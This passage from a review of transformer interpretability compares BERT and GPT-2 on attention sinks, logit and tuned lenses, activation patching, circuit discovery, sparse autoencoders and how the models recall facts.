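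Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to BERT's separator token, SEP, is a "no-op", meaning that the head does nothing. In head 8-10, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to SEP. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in the attention to SEP had very little effect on BERT's predictions. If SEP instead collected information about the passage for other heads to use, its own position should attend broadly to the text, but it puts over 90% of its attention on the SEP tokens.

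Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explain how a head can attend to something and do nothing. What a head adds for position $j$ is its weight times a transformed vector $f(x_j)$, so they measured the length of the product:

$$\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose SEP has an attention weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5, while a verb has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6. SEP contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the verb contributes 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, even though SEP has eight times the weight.

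SEP contributed little in the texts that Clark and colleagues had used, because its attention weight and the length of its vector tended to cancel out (a rank correlation of −0.69). The same pattern was weaker for CLS, full stops and commas. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length), while the weights hardly depended on how common a word was. BERT therefore gives common words less influence, which a map of attention weights doesn't show.

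The corrected measure still ignores direction, so it misses cases where two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out. But for SEP, its results match the earlier test of BERT's predictions, which makes the no-op reading fairly convincing.

### What GPT-2's heads attend to

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, carried out a similar study of GPT-2 small, using 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia for the measurements. For each head, they calculated the share of attention that connects grammatically related words:

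$$\frac{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)\, \mathrm{dep}(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{x} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}(x)}$$

The function $\mathrm{dep}$ is 1 if the two tokens are linked in the sentence's dependency tree and 0 otherwise. Before measuring how much attention followed these links, Vig and Belinkov removed all attention to the first token of each sentence, where heads seemed to attend when no other token was relevant. The first token received 57% of all attention, and over 97% in some heads, so the grammatical results describe less than half of GPT-2's attention.

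Attention follows grammatical relations most closely in the third to fifth of the twelve layers, though Vig and Belinkov place the peak in the middle layers. Most of the best heads in BERT are in higher layers. The peak may have little to do with grammar. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attends to the previous token, and neighbouring tokens in these sentences have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Heads that attended further away tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.73). Vig and Belinkov's baseline, the share of all token pairs that are related, doesn't account for distance, whereas Clark and colleagues' fixed rules do.

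The two studies therefore don't show whether GPT-2's heads follow grammar as closely as BERT's. Even if they do, some would have to work differently. BERT's best determiner head attends from "the" to a later noun, which is impossible in a causal model. A head that attends from a direct object back to its verb could exist in both, since English objects usually come after their verbs.

Other patterns in GPT-2 depend on content. One head in the tenth layer gives nouns 43% of its attention, twice the average. The five heads that attend most to determiners are all in the first four layers, and the five that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three.

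Several heads in the upper layers seem to help predict the next word. One attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the town helps predict the state. Another attends from an unfinished acronym to the part of the full name that supplies its next letters. A head in the sixth layer attends to words in repeated phrases, and is probably what *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) later called an induction head.

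### Attention sinks

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts a lot of attention regardless of its meaning. The first token is a sink in GPT-2, and SEP plays much the same role in BERT. Larger causal models have sinks too. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model whose first token received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer.

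The usual explanation for attention sinks is that the attention formula makes a head's weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that a sink is unavoidable for some tasks in which the model should react only to a trigger.

The attention sink is the first token in causal models and SEP in BERT. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the sink's location in causal models to the restriction on attention, which lets every later position attend to the first token but prevents the first token from receiving information from them. No position in BERT is special in this way. Clark and colleagues suggest that SEP attracts attention because it is in every input and is never masked during training.

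If this is right, a modern model without the restriction shouldn't be tied to the first token either. Masked diffusion language models are a good test because they generate text by filling in mask tokens over several steps, using context from both sides. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) was the first study of sinks in these models. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks move during generation and often fall on mask tokens or white space. The sink token also has the shortest vector, as in causal models, which resembles what Kobayashi and colleagues found for SEP. Giving these models a dedicated sink token in a fixed position improved their performance.

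*CTR-Sink* (2025) added sink tokens to RoBERTa and to Qwen, a causal model, to predict which items people will click on. Simply adding the tokens had a limited effect in Qwen. According to the paper, this is because Qwen already concentrates its attention on the first token and had no token like CLS in pretraining. Qwen's attention to the sink tokens increased greatly after an extra round of training in which it had to make its predictions from those tokens alone.

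Sinks can also arise without the usual attention formula. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports one in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that processes text in order and updates a running state instead of using attention heads. The "attention" here is a matrix derived from the model's equations, so the comparison is loose.

Similar sinks may also have different causes. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components that produce GPT-2's sink and finds that no single one of them is necessary for a sink in other models. The resemblance between SEP in BERT and the first token in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the two models produce their sinks in the same way.

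Researchers also disagree about whether sinks do nothing. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes BERT's special tokens as collecting information about the whole text. This is more plausible for CLS than for SEP. In BERT's last layer, CLS spreads its attention about as widely as an even split over 49 tokens, as it would if it were summarising the input for the second training task. For models that process both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that the sink contains global information that affects the output.

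Developers have tried to give heads a better way to contribute nothing to the output. For *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the AI company MiniMax tested a learned sink that isn't part of the text. This sink absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and MiniMax left the learned sink out of its final design.

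## What methods were developed on causal models, and do they work on BERT?

Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not how the result affects the model's output. The logit lens, activation patching and sparse autoencoders are meant to connect hidden states with predictions. All three are now associated with causal models, though none strictly requires one. The first two suit GPT-2 better than BERT because of BERT's design and training.

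### The logit lens

In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, applied GPT-2's output head to hidden states from the middle of the network. The post *interpreting GPT* named this technique the logit lens, because a logit is a token's score before the scores are converted to probabilities.

The method relies on the way each layer adds to the hidden state. Let $h_\ell$ be the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and let $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ be what that layer adds. In a model like GPT-2, the final scores are

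$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\left[h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\right] W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ turns it into one score per token. The logit lens leaves out everything that the remaining layers would add:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave words of the right general type, and then better guesses. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual first choice was usually already among the leading candidates.

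Some of the early guesses were wrong in understandable ways. After "GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" in earlier layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, although the real text continued with "billion". The lens therefore tracks what the model will predict, whether or not that is correct.

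Another text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became its top prediction only in the very last layers, even though the repetition was plain from the input.

At first, nostalgebraist thought that GPT-2 discarded the input token almost immediately, because the hidden states after the first layer already resembled the output much more than the input. Readers suggested also measuring the input token's rank among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which weakened this conclusion. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, so the hidden states had kept some trace of it.

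It isn't obvious that the lens should work. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could do the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its hidden states at every layer, and applying the output head to the earlier ones would then produce nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Its layers add to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so keeping the same format is easiest. Training also penalises large parameters, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

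### Where the lens fails, and the tuned lens

These reasons apply to other causal models too, but the lens works much worse on some of them. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the lens produced no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open causal model. On BLOOM and a small version of OPT, two other open models, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input token.

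The lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues' solution, the tuned lens, translates each hidden state before applying the output head:

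$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ makes up for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for differences in format between layer $\ell$ and the last layer. Training adjusts both so that the lens's output matches the model's final output. It doesn't use the correct next token, so the lens should be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn information that the model hasn't learned.

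On all the model families tested, the tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. A tuned lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from that model, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

A tuned lens can predict an answer before the model has computed it, because early hidden states may contain information that merely correlates with certain final predictions. Belrose and colleagues partly addressed this by deleting the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens. They found that these directions also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output.

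### Reading BERT with a lens

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tested a similar idea on a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 24-layer BERT-large, masking one word in each of BERT's sentences. For each layer, they used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to fit a matrix that maps its hidden states to the final ones. They checked how often the top token from an earlier layer was among the model's final top 1, 5 or 10.

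Applying BERT's output head directly to its first ten layers gave a match close to zero, even for the top 10 tokens. With the learned matrix, the match was between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and on how many tokens counted. The matrix also improved the match for GPT-2's top token by more than 20 percentage points in nearly all layers. Direct reading is therefore far from perfect in GPT-2 too, but it didn't fail as completely or across as many layers as in BERT.

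One of their examples is "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ___". These are the top three tokens at three layers:

| Layer | Direct reading | With the learned matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
| 24 | september, november, december | september, november, december |

Halfway through the network, the hidden state already contains enough information to predict a date, but in a format that the output head can't use. Yom Din and colleagues found the same pattern more generally when they checked the top five tokens at every layer for 50 sentences by hand. They judged 85.4% of the tokens plausible with the matrix and 52.8% without it.

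Several differences between the models could explain this. BERT rescales its hidden state after every addition, so its final state is not a simple sum of what each layer added, and the first formula above doesn't hold. Belrose and colleagues note that both lenses are meant mainly for models like GPT-2, which rescale only the input to each part of a layer.

The output heads differ too. GPT-2's head is a single matrix, while BERT's and RoBERTa's have an extra layer with a non-linear function. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, give this as the more important of their two reasons for focusing on GPT-2. They wanted to translate a model's parameters into words, which in theory requires a linear head.

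Linearity lets a researcher say how much each attention head contributed to a token's score. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the score and another subtracts 2. With a linear output head, the total effect is 1, the sum of the two contributions. If the output head first turns negative numbers into zero, the contributions measured separately are 3 and 0, which no longer add up to the total effect of 1. BERT's output head uses a smoother function, but it causes the same problem.

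The non-linear layer makes it harder to divide a prediction into contributions, but researchers can still read the prediction. Yom Din and colleagues did this by applying BERT's whole output head. Dar and colleagues also got good results on BERT despite the theoretical difficulty. They translated the parameters of two copies of BERT, trained from different random starting points, into words and found that each layer of one matched the same layer of the other.

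The difference in training may also matter. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token at every position, so a researcher can follow 14 predictions through the layers in one run of a 14-token text. BERT's output head is trained on only 15% of positions, most of which hold the mask token. Applying the lens to a visible word in BERT also reveals little, since the right answer is usually the word itself. To follow several predictions, a researcher has to mask the words in separate runs, or mask them all at once and lose some of the context.

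### Activation patching

The logit lens has a limitation on any model. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, it is correlational: it shows that a hidden state resembles a prediction, and not that the state caused it. Activation patching, which Yao and colleagues used to study subject-verb agreement, tests causes directly. For the sentence about the cabinet, the full procedure is:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet".
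2. Run the model on both and save its internal states.
3. Run it on the second input again, but replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the saved output from the first input.
4. Let the rest of the network run as usual and measure how far the prediction moves.
5. Repeat for other components.

Researchers usually express the result as a share of the largest change they could expect. If $D$ is the score for "are" minus the score for "is", the normalised effect is

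$$E = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{key}}}{D_{\text{keys}} - D_{\text{key}}}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the difference $D$ is 4 for "keys" and −2 for "key". Copying one head's output from the "keys" run into the "key" run raises $D$ from −2 to 1, so the effect is 3/6, or 0.5, and the head restores half of the preference for "are". If copying another head's output lowers $D$ to −3, the effect is −1/6, or about −0.17, so that head pushes the model further towards "is".

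The effects of patching are usually uneven across a model's components. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every attention head in three models that answer questions about images. Most heads had little effect on answers about where objects were, a few restored the right answer, and some had negative effects.

The copying can also go the other way, from "key" into "keys", as *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes. This tests whether the model needs a component, while the version above tests whether the component is enough to change the answer. The two tests can give different results when another component does the same job.

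Patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. According to *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass (the calculation that training uses to adjust parameters). The estimates can miss important components.

### Patching began on both kinds of model

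Two groups published early versions of this method in April 2020, one working mainly on GPT-2 and the other on BERT.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapts a method from the study of medical treatments. A drug may cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects their health. Researchers want to separate this indirect effect from the drug's direct effect. The paper applies the same analysis to language models, with a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate step instead of aspirin.

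They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" rose from 0.14 to 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" but set the neuron to the value it would have had with "man".

Vig and colleagues tested attention heads on sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the six most useful were in layers 4 and 5. They repeated some of the experiments on BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT). They report that their conclusions, including the concentration of the effect in a few components, also hold for masked models but "to a lesser extent".

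Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether BERT follows the rule that "not" reverses the direction of an inference. If children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers. A program can solve such problems by working out how the two nouns are related and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not".

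A BERT fine-tuned on an ordinary inference dataset got only 2.2% of the negated examples right. After more training on negated sentences with other nouns, it got 90%. To test whether the model now followed the rule, Geiger and colleagues looked for a hidden state that stored the relation between the nouns. Copying such a state from one example into another should reverse the answer if the two relations differed and leave it unchanged otherwise.

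They tried this for every pair of their 2,678 examples, about seven million swaps, at the changed noun's position in the third layer. BERT behaved as predicted for every swap within each of four groups of examples, the largest with 98 members. If the swaps had random effects, finding even one group of more than 20 would be extremely unlikely. But the groups cover only a small part of the dataset, and a search algorithm picked them out after the swaps. Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially" contains the rule, which is about as much as the evidence supports. They examined only one of 36 possible locations in full, so BERT may use the rule more widely than they could show.

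BERT therefore had its own patching studies from the beginning. Most of the well-known results that followed are about causal models.

### Induction heads

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, a causal model often predicts B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defines an induction head by this behaviour.

Ferrando and colleagues explain that the usual mechanism needs two heads. Suppose a story mentions "Daisy Finch" and later says "Daisy" again, with each name as one token. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about "Daisy" into the hidden state at "Finch". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Daisy" uses that information to attend to "Finch" and copy it into the prediction. Because the second head relies on the first one's output, the mechanism needs at least two layers. Researchers found it in two-layer attention-only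 models, but not in one-layer ones.

Researchers often identify induction heads by giving a model the same random sequence of tokens twice, so that grammar and meaning can't help it predict the next token. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) classifies a head as an induction head if, during the second copy, it puts more than 0.3 of its attention on the token that followed the current token in the first copy. By this test, ordinary causal models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads.

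*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes some heads that copy token by token and other heads that copy whole words or expressions and also help translate single words. Disabling the token-level heads made models paraphrase texts that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

A masked model would need a slightly different mechanism. BERT predicts "Finch" at the blank after the second "Daisy", not at "Daisy" itself, and the input at the blank is only a mask token. A head there could attend to another position that follows "Daisy". It could also use the words after the blank, which aren't available to a causal model. The usual scores, such as the one in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), measure attention from the later copy to the earlier one, so a low score wouldn't prove that BERT has no heads for copying.

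### How GPT-2 finds the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study, found induction heads in an unexpected role. It examined how GPT-2 small completes two-clause sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the second clause. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

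Ordinary patching doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which changes a head's output only along its direct routes to a chosen destination. They took the replacement values from sentences with three unrelated names, none repeated. They first looked for the heads that affect the output directly, then for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the network.

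The result was a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes:

| Class | Position | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the word after the first "John" | mark this position as coming after "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | detect that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | provide a similar signal by another route |
| Subject-inhibition heads | the final "to" | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
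| Name movers | the final "to" | attend to "Mary" and copy the name into the prediction |
| Negative name movers | the final "to" | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | the final "to" | take over if the name movers stop working |

In this task, the induction heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John" instead of predicting the next word, so knowing what a head does in one task is not enough to know what it does in another.

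Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they disabled all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the difference in score between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. They suspect the backup heads result from dropout during training, which rewards models that still work without some of their parts.

They set three tests for the circuit. The first, faithfulness, is whether the circuit can do the task on its own. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the three-name sentences, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's score difference. The second, minimality, is whether the circuit needs all its parts. Each head made a difference of at least 1% in some version of the circuit.

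The circuit did worse on completeness. If it contains everything that matters, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have similar effects. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads, but when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging sets, they found a discrepancy as large as 87% of the original score difference. So the full model has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

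A circuit can also score well on faithfulness while leaving out relevant components. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model on this measure, although it was clearly less complete.

Understanding the circuit led to a successful prediction. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and GPT-2 assigned the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

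The explanation also leaves out the feed-forward layers. GPT-2 can't do the task without them, though it usually can with only one removed. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some of the heads that directly affect the output didn't attend to either name, so the circuit may not apply even to other models in the same family.

More recent work questions the tests. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out that nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary language model, so a faithfulness score is only a stand-in for comparing a proposed circuit with the real one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that patching a chosen direction in the hidden state can activate a route that the model normally doesn't use. The answer then changes as predicted, but the patch only shows a way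 to control the model, not how it normally works.

### Tracing information through BERT

Wang and colleagues' backward search was easier because changing a word in a causal model can't affect earlier positions. Their example sentence has 14 tokens, and the second "John" is the tenth, so changing that name can alter only 60 of the 168 hidden states.

To give BERT the same task, a researcher would add a mask token and a full stop. With BERT's CLS and SEP tokens, the input has 18 tokens. Changing the second "John" can alter all 216 hidden states.

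The number of possible routes also grows much faster in BERT. If we count routes by the positions the information occupies after the first and second layers, GPT-2 has 15 three-layer routes from the second "John" to the position where it makes its prediction, while BERT has 324. Lasri and colleagues found that cutting the direct connection from the subject to the verb did limited damage to agreement, which suggests that BERT uses indirect routes.

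None of this prevents patching, because a researcher can copy a component's output in any network. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) used path patching to find a circuit in a 12-layer cross-encoder based on BERT. A cross-encoder reads a search query and a document together and scores the document's relevance.

They compared pairs of documents such as "Quebec is a small city in Canada" and the same sentence with "Quebec" added at the end. Working backwards from the relevance score, they found three groups of heads. Matching heads in the early layers connect the query's words with identical or similar words in the document. Two heads in the middle layers spread information about the rarer words across the query. Four heads in layer 10 then pass the result to the CLS token, which the model uses to compute the score.

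Most of those four heads give rare query words more attention (the correlation was 0.88 for one of them). This resembles BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher when they contain the query's words, especially rare ones. The account is about as detailed as the one for GPT-2, though it covers only attention heads and the initial word vectors.

Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, studied three such models on many datasets. Patching would have taken too much computing power at that scale, so they instead disabled connections and used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed.

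Their results show that for most of the layers, information flows in both directions between the query and the document, and both directions matter. This makes BERT hard to trace. The information then collects at the query's words and reaches CLS only in the last few layers. In a causal model that read the query first, the query's hidden states could not receive information from the document.

Vast and colleagues also found that MiniLM, the type of model Lu and colleagues had studied, seems to rely on signs that a document is irrelevant, while the other two models rely on signs that it is relevant. Lu and colleagues' circuit may therefore not describe other BERT-based models.

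Patching results also depend on the design of the search system. *MechIR* (2025) patched a cross-encoder and a bi-encoder, which processes the query and the document separately. Adding a query word to the document consistently activated several heads in the cross-encoder, but the effect in the bi-encoder was not concentrated in any single head.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) reports patching on BERT, but it changes the hidden states only after BERT has finished running, so it shows what a probe relies on and not what BERT does with the information. Blicharz and Grunwald trained probes to distinguish human from AI-written text using BERT's hidden states at CLS. They selected fewer than 1% of the numbers in those states and replaced them with values from AI-written texts. This flipped the probe's classification of human texts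 in 1% to 8% of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as replacing random numbers did.

Much of this research concerns search models, probably because they output a single relevance score, which makes the effect of patching easy to measure. It is less informative about how the original BERT fills in a missing word.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties have to share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network intended to separate these properties. It is trained on the language model's hidden states while the language model stays fixed.

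For a hidden state $x$, it computes a long list of feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. There are many more features than numbers in $x$. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

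$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Some autoencoders instead keep only the $K$ strongest features and set the rest to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name the feature.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a hidden state accurately from the wrong features. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a language model represents plural words with the direction (1, 0), past tense with (0, 1) and formal style with (0.6, 0.8). It produces the hidden state (3, 4) by adding 3 units of "plural" to 4 units of "past tense". An autoencoder with these three features could reconstruct the state the same way, with a sparsity penalty of 7. But 5 units of "formal" give the same state with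 a penalty of 5, so training favours the wrong explanation.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how well autoencoders do when the right answer is known. They trained a small causal model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons per layer, and allowed only eight of them to be active at a time, which forced each neuron to specialise. A chatbot given a description of a neuron was right 87% of the time about which texts would activate it, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

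They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one feed-forward layer, giving it the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time. For each real neuron, they found the closest learned feature and measured how similar the two directions were. The average similarity was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match.

A transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict a layer's output from its input, did better, with 0.709. It has to imitate the layer's computation, not just rebuild the result. The test used a tiny model with an unusual design, so the figures may differ for larger models. But the conditions favoured the autoencoder, and it still recovered most neurons only roughly.

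Autoencoders should also be compared with linear probes. A probe needs labelled examples and finds only the property it was trained on, while an autoencoder needs no labels and may find features that nobody thought to look for. This helps when exploring a model but matters less when a researcher already knows what to detect. Blicharz and Grunwald's probes, for example, kept most of their accuracy with only 45 to 62 of the 9,216 numbers they started from, which gave a short list of relevant components without an autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* argues that claims of usefulness need suitable comparisons on real tasks, and that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation attached to it is wrong.

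The method doesn't require a causal model, since autoencoders are trained on hidden states, and researchers have applied it to masked models of proteins. But the example autoencoders in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) were all made for the causal language models GPT-2, Gemma and Llama.

With BERT, a researcher would first have to decide which hidden states to use. BERT predicts missing words from the states at mask tokens, but most of the text it processes in practice contains no mask tokens. Naming the features would also be harder. In GPT-2, multiplying a feature's direction by the output matrix gives a rough list of the words it makes more likely. This doesn't carry over directly to BERT because its output head is non-linear, and fine-tuned BERT models usually lack that head.

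## Where are facts stored in each kind of model?

Most of the studies described so far examined only one kind of model, but researchers have looked for stored facts in both BERT and GPT-2. They started by measuring how many facts BERT could recall.

### How many facts can BERT recall?

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called LAMA (for "language model analysis"). It turns facts from databases into sentences with a gap, such as "Adolphe Adam died in ___". A model gets a point if it ranks the right word above every other word in a shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. Every answer is a single token, and the models receive no fine-tuning.

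These are the results on the largest set of facts, in percent. Transformer-XL is a causal model, and the guessing column shows the score for always giving a relation's most common answer:

| Type of relation | Facts | Guessing | Transformer-XL | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (a country's capital) | 937 | 1.8 | 36.5 | 74.5 |
| Many-to-one (place of birth) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 18.0 | 34.2 |
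| Many-to-many (shares a border with) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| All | 34,039 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 32.3 |

BERT-large did about as well as a program that extracts facts from text (33.8%), even though that program was given sentences stating the facts and help with matching names. But BERT-large's lead over guessing ranged from 73 points on capitals to 2 points on many-to-many relations. The scoring was also strict. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT's first choice, "dogs", counted as wrong because the expected answer was "dog".

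The table doesn't show that masked models recall facts better than causal ones, because BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and Transformer-XL on 103 million. Petroni and colleagues left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not yet released the large version, and the small one had done very badly on another question-answering test.

Some of BERT's correct answers came from stereotypes about names. In an example from *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), BERT-base correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, another French actor, presumably because his name sounds Italian.

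To measure the effect, they first removed questions that contain their own answer, such as who makes the Fiat Multipla. This lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 22.3%. They then removed questions about people whose names BERT associated with the right answer, which lowered it to 20.2%. The second filter is rather harsh, since BERT may also have learned some of those facts properly. About two-thirds of the original score remained after both filters, so names explain only part of BERT's success.

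### Birds cannot fly

BERT's predictions often fail to account for the word "not". Ettinger tested this in *What BERT is not* (2019) with simple sentences about categories. In affirmative sentences such as "A hammer is an ___", both sizes of BERT always gave a true completion such as "object" a higher probability than a false one such as "insect". They still gave "object" the higher probability in "A hammer is not an ___", where it makes the sentence false, and they made the same error in every negated sentence of this type.

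The models did much better on more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___". BERT-large gave the true completion a higher probability than the false one in every negated sentence, but the full set, including affirmative sentences, had only 16. Ettinger suspects that statements like these are more common in the training data.

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to the LAMA questions. On many-to-one relations, the top answer stayed the same 45% of the time for BERT-large and 47% for Transformer-XL, a causal model. On capitals, the figures were 23% and 89%. Causal models therefore had the same problem, though BERT did slightly better overall. The test is a little unfair to both, because a question like "Lexus is not owned by ___" has many right answers and the models could not leave the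 blank empty.

Kassner and Schütze also put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but it completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". When the misleading word was a wrong answer that BERT had already ranked highly, accuracy on many-to-one relations fell from 100% to 40%. A random word reduced it to 78%. With twenty neutral sentences between the misleading word and the question, accuracy was still only 59%.

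They concluded that BERT matches patterns more than it recalls facts. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) cites similar evidence, including answers that change when the question is reworded. But pattern matching can't easily explain how BERT-large got three-quarters of the capitals right. It must have stored associations between particular countries and cities, even if it often applies them in the wrong context.

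### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Geva and colleagues studied a model that predicts the next word and suggested that feed-forward layers work like a memory. Each neuron has two sets of weights, called its key and its value. The key determines which hidden states activate the neuron, and the value is a vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state in proportion to its activity. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention heads.) A neuron could store a fact if its key matched "the capital of Ireland" and its value raised the score of "Dublin".

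Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT-base. For each fact, they used the following procedure:

1. Write several versions of the question, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They had about nine per relation.
2. Score every neuron at the masked position by its effect on the right answer.
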